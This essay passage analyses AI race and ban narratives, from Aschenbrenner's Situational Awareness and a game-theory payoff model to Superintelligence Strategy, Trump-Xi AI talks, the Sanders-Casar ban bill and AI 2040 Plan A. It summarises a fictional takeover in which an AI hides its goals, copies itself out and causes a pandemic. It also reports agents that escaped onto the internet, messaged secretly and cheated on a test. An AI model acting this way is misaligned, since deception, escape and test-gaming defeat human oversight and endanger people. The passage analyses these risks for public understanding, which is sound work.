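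Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". But he also calls The Project the only sane option, and argues that if it is inevitable, "earlier seems better". A reader who accepts that it is inevitable no longer has to decide whether the government should run it, only when to start. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply, accepts that investment will grow enormously and produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that a government takeover must follow. The objection is a good one, because the American military already depends on advanced chips that private companies design and make, and the government has not taken over that industry.

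In *V. Parting Thoughts* of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls his story the "single most likely scenario", though he is almost certain that important parts are wrong. He also gives his readers a role, writing that the job of preventing a collapse falls to "you and your buddies and their buddies". An AI researcher or a Pentagon official who reads Aschenbrenner can see where their own decisions would matter, whereas Saffron Huang could not see where hers would in *AI 2027*.

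### What happened in Washington

Fortune reports that technology founders and investors shared the essays, policymakers and national security officials passed them around, and Ivanka Trump praised them on social media. The clearest effect was on investment. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund at the same time, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. But investors could back his view of AI stocks without agreeing with him about China. The fund also gave him a financial interest in his own forecast.

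The essays' influence on Congress's advisers is plausible but unproven. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) came out five months after the essays, with the approval of all twelve commissioners. Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It proposed long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies and priority access to supplies, close to the arrangement Aschenbrenner had described. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues, but the published interview does not mention Aschenbrenner. Kuiken may have read the essays, but anyone who thinks of AI as a decisive weapon is likely to think of the Manhattan Project even without reading them.

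The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, is connected to *Situational Awareness* only by coincidence. The plan opens with the statement that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Asia Times quotes a further passage that compares this with the space race and predicts that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards. Aschenbrenner would welcome some of the measures, such as more electricity, secure data centres for the military and stricter enforcement of export controls. Others conflict with his advice. The administration wanted to encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download, while he warned that open release would hand superintelligence to China. The plan proposes no government AGI project. It treats the race mainly as a contest to get the world to use American technology, and a country can lead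 that contest without a decisive weapon.

Talk of a race was also much older than the essays. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The 2021 *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence describes the commission's mission as maintaining "the United States' advantage" in the field. Aschenbrenner added dates, a decisive weapon and a government project to a rivalry that officials already took for granted. An expert on AI governance told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom" inside the leading AI companies and packaged it very well. AI companies tell such stories too. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, and in the bad one, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI after American computing power has helped China catch up.

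The government has not made the first move Aschenbrenner wanted. Dubach found that by May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this assessment is provisional. But these political predictions were the part of his story that depended on readers acting on it.

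### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. It could stop governments from considering other ways to develop AI and could make rivals suspicious enough to start a real race. Competitors might then neglect safety or fight each other, and a winner might gain too much power. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes the claim that China was racing the United States to superintelligence.

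A former strategist in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, made the same charge to Fortune, saying that Aschenbrenner's race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked at OpenAI when Aschenbrenner did, worried that people who want to accelerate AI regardless of the consequences would use the essays even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them. Aschenbrenner does disagree with them in part, since he wants America to be far enough ahead that it can slow down.

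The commission's report shows what worries the critics. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The almost 800-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it, and it gives no evidence that China was doing so. Kuiken told Axios that Americans should assume China might surprise them at any time. Caution of this kind has misled American leaders before. In the late 1950s politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States built up its forces in response. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

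A simple example shows how a story could cause a race. Suppose a country and its rival can each either restrain their AI development or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the country.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both countries to hold back, perhaps because a country that races alone still risks losing control of its AI. The worst is to hold back while the rival races. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which is when *p* is more than two thirds.

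If the country's leaders think there is a 70 percent chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so they hold back. If a story about a ruthless rival lowers their estimate to 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race. A rival with the same payoffs sees this and races too. Both end up with 2 instead of 4, and the story about the rival seems to have been true from the start.

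The effect depends on where leaders start. A fall from 95 to 85 percent would not change their decision, and neither would a fall from 50 to 30 percent, because at 50 percent they would already be racing. JD Vance's worry that a pause would leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI suggests he was well below the threshold. To show that a story caused a race, critics would need evidence that leaders were close to changing their minds.

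In other situations the story makes no difference. Suppose that racing while the rival holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains lasting power. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back for every value of *p*. The country races even if it is certain that its rival will not. Both countries still end up with 2, with or without the story.

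Aschenbrenner's argument against a treaty implies this second situation, in which the prize for cheating is too large to resist. His critics have something more like the first in mind. They disagree mainly about how much a country would gain by racing alone, which depends on whether a lead would be decisive and whether the leader could control its AI. Nobody knows either of these things yet, so a persuasive writer can influence beliefs about the prize as well as about the rival. Readers who become convinced that a lead would be decisive may start to believe they are in the second situation rather than the first, even if the real payoffs have not changed.

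So far there is limited evidence that talk of a race has led governments to race. After two years of such talk, neither the United States nor China appeared to have started the kind of national project that *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* predicted. American companies were certainly racing, but they had reason to fear one another as well as China, which a story with countries as its main characters can miss.

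### Sabotage instead of victory

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI (Nusca, 2025). All three cared about competition with China, and Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission that wanted to maintain America's advantage. But they objected that a rival would not accept second place while another country built a weapon that could dominate it.

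They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to gain dominance through AI, others can sabotage the attempt, at first by spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Because each country knows this, none has much reason to try. The paper also calls for governments to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists, and for the United States to make more of its own chips. The United States is still the leading character, but it aims to stop anyone, including itself, from winning outright.

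The payoff example shows why this might work. Suppose the threat of sabotage cuts the value of racing alone to 1. Racing is then worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, and restraint is better when *p* is above 40 percent. Leaders who had lowered their estimate of *p* to 60 percent would still hold back. The threat also removes the larger payoff that made racing irresistible in the second situation. Deterrence can therefore succeed with less trust than a treaty would need.

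Aschenbrenner foresaw the same danger. Countries will have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's AI data centres before it gets too far ahead, he says, which is one reason he expects the period to be so unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which would follow an attack, sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so governments would have to act on incomplete intelligence about how close it was. If progress depends on better algorithms running in ordinary data centres, they may not notice in time, and they may also attack a project that was no threat. Deterrence would work best if AI developed slowly and visibly, but Aschenbrenner expects the decisive part to take less than a year.

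### Trump and Xi discuss AI

Talks between the two governments in 2026 partly tested the race story. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). They made some progress in September, when Xi spent three days in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

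Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two leaders differed on wider rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's position is weak evidence that China would hold back, because a country that is behind has good reason to want the country ahead to slow down.

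Competition continued throughout. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and hugging briefly while the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition.

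These agreements are evidence against a crude race story in which rivals cannot cooperate at all, but they hardly affect Aschenbrenner's version, because neither country has to slow its AI development to keep them. Similarly, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. The new channel could still matter if it gives each government better information about the other, since a small rise in confidence can prevent a race in the first payoff example. New chip controls may lower Beijing's confidence.

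Bessent also said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips. If he is right, and if chips limit what China can do, the United States may already have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner thought would give it time for safety and let it offer China a deal. Bessent concluded instead that America should protect the lead. Aschenbrenner's strategy depends on the government recognising when it is far enough ahead to slow down, but he doesn't clearly explain how it would know.

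## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the campaign for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who builds it first. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable. Unlike Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants America to build superintelligence before China does, they want governments to halt its development worldwide. More than 50,000 people have since signed a statement calling for a prohibition, and two members of Congress have introduced a bill to impose one.

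Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. According to a MIRI fundraising appeal (2025), it worked mainly on making such AI safe until about 2022, then turned to raising an alarm. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls how bleak that moment was. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Unlike that slogan, the book gives supporters something to work for, because it ends with a demand.

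### The argument and the story

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the AI performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they can't tell from the result what goals it has acquired. One parable in the book, retold in a reader's *Book Review*, describes aliens who care intensely about having the correct number of stones in their nests. An AI might pursue a goal just as intensely, even if it seems equally pointless to people. If the AI were far more intelligent than people, it could take whatever resources it needed, and they would get no second attempt at training it properly.

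The second part of the book, "One Extinction Scenario", is a story about Sable, a reasoning model trained by a company called Galvanic. Sable has a long memory and thinks in strings of numbers instead of English. While working on a large collection of mathematics problems for Galvanic, Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants if people could not restrict or retrain it, and it hides this conclusion from the company.

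Once Galvanic has customers using Sable, the AI copies itself onto computers the company does not control, acquires money, and finds people to help it. It then causes a pandemic that comes in several waves, and the survivors rely more and more on AI for treatments and for work the dead used to do. When Sable no longer needs people, it makes itself far more intelligent and uses up the planet.

Much of the story follows Sable's reasoning, so the opponent gets more attention than opponents usually get in strategic stories. Freedman would approve of the attempt at empathy. But Yudkowsky and Soares had no superintelligence to observe, so they couldn't check their account against its past behavior, as a general can with an enemy.

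*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, explains that the scenario is told as a story because "stories can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot". It also says the scenario "isn't a prediction" and warns readers not to fixate on it. Yudkowsky and Soares adjusted the story's speed to suit their audience. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* notes that experts said in 2021 that AI would not master language soon, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Real events can move that abruptly, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought a plot that did so would feel less plausible. The story's pace therefore doesn't show how fast they expect a real takeover to be.

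### Knowing the end without knowing the route

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a plot made of many plausible choices soon becomes unlikely, as critics said of *AI 2027*. They answer that the outcome can be easier to predict than the route because "many paths lead to the same destination". A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the moves but can predict who will win. *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the website, says that Sable has many options and that the story follows one chosen arbitrarily.

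This is a sound answer to critics who dispute only one route to takeover. Suppose a hostile superintelligence has ten independent ways of taking over, each with a 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If someone proves that the virus could never work, nine ways remain and the chance is still about 87 percent.

But the calculation assumes an AI that is hostile and strong enough to try. If a reader assigns a 50 percent chance to the AI being hostile, and a 50 percent chance to a hostile AI being strong enough, the chance of disaster falls to about 22 percent. Adding more routes cannot raise it above 25 percent. The chess comparison has the same limit, because the rules guarantee that the grandmaster is trying to win. The dispute is over whether an AI would try to beat humanity, and the story can't settle it because Yudkowsky and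 Soares decided what Sable wants before the plot began.

Several critics focus on this part of the case. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a sympathetic video about the book but also lists hostile responses. One is "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In another, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how human-like the motivations of a safe AI need to be. If they don't need to be very human-like, an AI could have some odd preferences but no motivation to seize power, and the argument from strange goals to extinction would need another step.

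Sable's design also makes the plot easier. AI in Context, which retold the story in a video, explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable abilities that the most powerful models lacked but might plausibly gain within a few years. One of these is reasoning in raw numbers. If Galvanic's staff could have read Sable's thoughts in English, they might have caught the plan on the first night. The *AI 2027* team made a similar concession about its own story.

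The charge of being unfalsifiable is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say life with AI may be mostly fine until "some Tuesday that starts out like any other", when AIs become able to cut people out. Years of good behaviour before then would prove very little. They can fairly reply that a danger may be real even if nobody can test for it safely. But a reader who finds their argument about goals unconvincing can't wait for later evidence to settle the question, because that evidence would come too late.

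Kraus thinks, as the review's title indicates, that the case depends on three unsettled questions. Another reviewer agrees with most of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but would amend the title to say that everyone "(probably)" dies. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in the New York Times, according to an encyclopedia article about it, while The Guardian urged people to read it.

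People can want a ban without sharing the authors' confidence. For many, a 10 percent chance of extinction would be enough, if a ban would work and its drawbacks were not too great. The less certain the disaster, the more the decision depends on those two conditions, and the Sable story offers no evidence about either.

### One sentence, many signatures

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 700 people had signed by launch day, including Prince Harry, Richard Branson and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center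 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the total at over 50,000 and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute was surprised that Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed.

The institute had organised a better-known letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, which never happened. A signatory of the new statement, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this time the demand was for a ban rather than a temporary pause, but the wording is loose enough that a computer scientist who expects the safety problem to be solved in ten years can sign, and so can a pastor who thinks people should never build such a thing. Neither has to say who would judge whether scientists agree, how anyone would measure public support, or what would happen if one country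 refused.

One supporter linked the statement to the book, writing in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that the risks were "also known as" the book's title. But the institute had been campaigning for years, and the statement's publication a month after the book is not evidence that the book led to it.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate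 death penalty" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a bill that would forbid any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people in the field would call the first of these human-level AI and reserve "superintelligence" for something well beyond it, so the ban would apply at a lower level of capability than its name suggests.

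The bill also forbids systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the abilities to deceive humans, to modify their own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate research and hack into computers. By the sponsors' account, the leading companies would already be breaking the law. Supporters might welcome that result, but it goes well beyond what the Statement's signatories accepted.

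The bill has not become law. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders was still asking for the full ban in a Senate speech in early December, saying he would "rather be safe than sorry".

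### How much of this did the book cause?

The book's clearest effect in Congress was on a different bill. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, an announcement from the office of Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, quotes the book's title as a summary of the risk and says that Soares was consulted on the bill. Sherman also held up a copy of the book at a hearing in January 2026. He accepted the book's warning, but his bill would fund research into monitoring AI for goals of its own instead of imposing the ban the book calls for. The announcement says that a future pause is unlikely.

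The link to Sanders is real but weaker. MIRI (2026) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers to brief him, and that he released a video of the meeting. *yams's Shortform* adds that Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* was there too, and that the video was drawing about 200,000 views an hour before interest dropped steeply. In March Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which cites the Statement among its reasons. In April he held a forum whose speakers included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Chinese researchers. One of the Chinese researchers called the US-China race an "inaccurate narrative", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Sanders had therefore heard the case for international limits from several people,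 and nobody can say how much Yudkowsky and Soares added.

When Sanders announced the ban, he told a true story instead of Sable's. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), he wrote, "This is not science fiction," and described how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet against the company's intentions, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

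The incident resembles the opening of Sable's escape, which weakens the objection that such a plot is far-fetched. An important difference is that the agents were trying to find the answers to a test, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) explains, and people found out. A believer in the book can see the incident as AIs pursuing something their makers never intended, and a sceptic can see it as a cheating problem that investigators uncovered. It was more useful to a politician than any scenario because nobody could dismiss it as invented.

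Other campaigns were running at the same time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes AI safety groups sponsoring social media posts and running an eight-week fellowship for online creators that required them to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. Because so many people were spreading similar warnings, a rise in public concern would be poor evidence for the influence of any one campaign.

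### Allies with different reasons

Freedman puts coalitions near the centre of strategy, and allies often share an interest without sharing a view of the world. Sanders and Bannon attended the same AI conference in September 2026, and both oppose data centres. Sanders complains that "Big Tech oligarchs" are deciding humanity's future. Yudkowsky and Soares think it doesn't matter who builds the AI, hence the "anyone" in their title. A publicly owned laboratory answerable to Congress might satisfy much of Sanders's complaint, but Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect the AI it built to kill everyone.

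The difference already affects policy. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which would be worth most if those companies prospered. After the data centre bill, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that the new populism about AI was "not quite working out" as safety advocates might have hoped. Some of Sanders's natural allies dislike the partnership for the opposite reason. The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, hosted by prominent critics of the AI industry, devoted an episode to what it called his "descent into doomerism".

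MIRI is trying to win over people who do not share its main concern, human extinction. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduces a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more open to its views.

A simple demand helps to hold such a group together. "Don't build it" fits on a placard, and people can understand it without knowing how AI training works. It also gives supporters a first move, such as signing petitions, marching or writing to Congress, which viewers of *The Day After* lacked. Disagreements emerge when someone drafts a law. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach" and did not endorse the bill.

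### Enforcing a ban, and living with one

The slogan leaves out enforcement, but MIRI has published a sample treaty and a study of how countries could check on one another. Inspectors would track where AI chips are, make sure nobody uses them for large-scale training, and test what models can do. In another paper, MIRI compared four ways of governing AI, including an American national project of the kind Aschenbrenner wants, and concluded that only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

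Counting chips gets harder as algorithms improve. At the roughly threefold yearly rate that Aschenbrenner assumed, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need roughly 100 after six years of a ban, and inspectors would have to look for something the size of a server room. The authors would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well. That would slow the fall in the number of chips needed, but policing what scientists study and publish would be more intrusive than guarding data centres, and the rules would be easier to evade.

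A ban in one country would not meet Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the new department would have to seek agreements with the State Department's help, but the pause would begin whether or not any were reached. Trump told the United Nations that September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody wins, so a government that understood the danger would want to stop for its own sake. A treaty would be fairly easy to keep if Chinese and American leaders both believed this, but if only one side did, the other would see a chance to get ahead.

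The proposals differ on how long a ban should last. The Statement would lift it once scientists agreed and the public consented, while the bill makes it permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will use the time to become much better at the problem, perhaps by finding ways to enhance human intelligence, which could take decades. Throughout that time, success would mean that nothing happened, and it is hard to prove that a warning prevented something, as George Chesney's admirers discovered after 1871.

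The losses from a ban would be easier to see. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), a statement from a technology think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too looks forward to medical advances. The loss to medicine would depend on whether the most useful systems fall below the bill's limit, which is set at human performance. Each year of a ban would give more patients and companies a reason to ask for a higher limit.

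## AI 2040: Plan A, a policy proposal written as a scenario

Readers of *AI 2027* complained that it described a disaster and gave them nothing to do about it. On 9 July 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation also written as a story. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen led the project, and Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead joined as authors. In *AI 2040*, a short announcement of the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of".

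Unlike the descriptive *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* mainly shows what its authors think should happen, but it also contains a forecast. On the scenario's website, the AI Futures Project explains that it recommends the plan without expecting governments to adopt it, and that "the subsequent effects depicted are predictions". Because those predictions are conditional on adoption, critics can't check most of *AI 2040* against events, as they could month by month with *AI 2027*, unless governments try the plan.

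### A deal in 2029, superintelligence in 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo went through the story in August on a podcast from Lawfare, a site about law and national security. In it, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which changes little. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the authors leave open who wins. In 2029 the winner makes a deal with China.

Both countries declare what computing power they have and pause the training of new models, while existing models go on serving customers. Training resumes in January 2030 under "total research transparency". All new AI chips go to new data centres, where inspectors from the United States, China and other countries work side by side. Some of these centres only run finished models for users. Their activity stays private, but slow connections between the chips make them very inefficient for training. Companies do research and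 train models in the other centres, where nearly everything is published. The main exception is the trained models, because terrorists or a secret project could use them, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

Publishing the research lets each country check that the other is keeping the deal and helps weaker companies catch up. Kokotajlo wants leading companies in several countries. If they were all in one country, he said, its government could nationalise them and one man would control all the AIs.

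If the deal broke down after a few years, both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it, and a new race would go faster. The new data centres therefore have kill switches that either country can use. As a cruder safeguard, China builds its new centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could quickly seize them. The owner would then destroy its own chips to stop the rival from using them. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles the sabotage that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, but here both countries agree beforehand to make their data centres easy to destroy, in the hope that destroying them would not start a war.

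Even with the slowdown, life would change quickly. By 2035 AIs are as good as top professionals in almost every field. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of another interview with Kokotajlo, says that the economy roughly doubles every year and that only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the middle of the decade. The rest live partly on a "Citizen's Dividend" from the government. In 2040, once experts are confident that AIs can be trusted, people hand control to the AIs. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

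### Four other plans

The candidates of 2028 have five options, which Kokotajlo arranged roughly by speed.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as it can, which is the default |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety while staying ahead of China |
| B | Slows down a little more, and holds China back with export controls, cyber sabotage or air strikes |
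| A | Makes a deal with China that both can verify, then develops AI slowly and in the open |
| S | Agrees with China to shut frontier development down |

Plan C can last only as long as the American lead, which Kokotajlo put at about six months. Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal to use part of a two-year lead for safety work is a version of Plan C with a longer lead. MIRI, which wants a worldwide ban, favours a version of Plan S. Kokotajlo admitted that the list is incomplete. For example, the United States could slow down alone and hope that China does the same.

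The team is sympathetic to Plan S but thinks a halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. It points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after thirty years, and that the longer a halt lasts, the more time a secret project has to succeed. The choice between the two plans depends largely on how long a deal would last. If it lasted, Plan S would avoid the danger of building stronger AIs. If it collapsed after ten years, Plan S would leave people with ten years of thinking about weak AIs, while Plan A would leave them with experience of stronger ones and many more chips to race with.

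MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because researchers who rely on AIs to solve the safety problem would probably get wrong answers. But blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a comment in which Soares called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. Soares thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that would persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

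### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040: Plan A* is written as a story partly to test its own policy. AI Futures Project had described the method in 2025 in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every company and government has already done whatever best serves its interests. The writer then tries less convenient assumptions, such as safety research turning out much harder than expected, a chief executive secretly wanting to be a dictator, or China having time to build its own chip industry. If the proposal fails, the writer changes it or gives it up.

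The team's own example comes from an early draft of *AI 2040*, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could code better than any human. While writing the scene, they noticed that each country would need a way to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. A policy paper could have called for "a verified agreement" without anyone noticing the gap. They went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". Writing the scene also changed what they wanted governments to do now.

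The method can also expose goals that nobody has thought through. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks people who want to beat China to AGI what they would do next. China would presumably start a crash programme, and the winner would have perhaps a year to sabotage the programme, buy China off or do nothing. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal from a position of strength, but many advocates of a race don't say what they would do after winning.

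The AI Futures Project treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. It also warns that writers may overestimate the chance of a future they have worked out in detail.

### When one author writes every part

A more basic weakness is that the people testing the plan also decide how everyone responds to it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, says that America "makes only good choices" in it, while other countries "behave naturally" and try to thwart America when that suits them. But China's behaviour in the scenario is based on what half a dozen forecasters expect it to do, and none of them is in the Chinese government.

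One reader commented on the 2025 post that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them and who will obey without being forced. AI Futures Project replied to a related comment that it did not believe the world was in equilibrium. It used the idea of equilibrium as a check, so that an author whose plan needs a president to act against his interests has to explain why he would.

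The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a stress test cannot assume the political change a policy depends on. He thinks there may be no deal that both governments would accept. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the two things Washington would be least willing to give. If the deal preserved America's lead, Beijing would see it as containment. He also objects that *AI 2040* has Chinese leaders agree once they understand superintelligence, much as Aschenbrenner expected them to "wake up" and race. They might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that the Communist Party controls.

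Verification shows how the problem arises even when scrutiny works. "AI 2040: Plan A" identifies a gap in verification and includes a programme to fill it, but the programme succeeds in the story because the writers chose that outcome. The deal needs inspectors to account for about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years. By Friedman's account, the proposal's own assessment is that much of the core work has not started or is behind schedule.

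Mowshowitz answers critics who doubt Plan A's politics by recalling the pandemic. In January 2020 few people would have predicted long lockdowns or trillions of dollars in cash payments, and international agreements often look impossible until the parties sign them. This is a fair warning against calling anything politically impossible, but each government could hand out money on its own. Plan A needs two rivals to change their minds at about the same time, and it needs Canadian voters to accept Chinese data centres placed in Canada because American troops could easily seize them there.

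The best remedy is to let somebody else play the other side. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Japanese officers tested their plan in war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the officer playing the Americans placed a fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they won much as the officer had in the game. Kokotajlo would like officials in Washington to test AI plans this way, and his team already runs tabletop exercises. But a player has to guess what China's leader would do, just as an author does, and Midway shows that planners can ignore a game whose result they dislike.

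### Dry tinder

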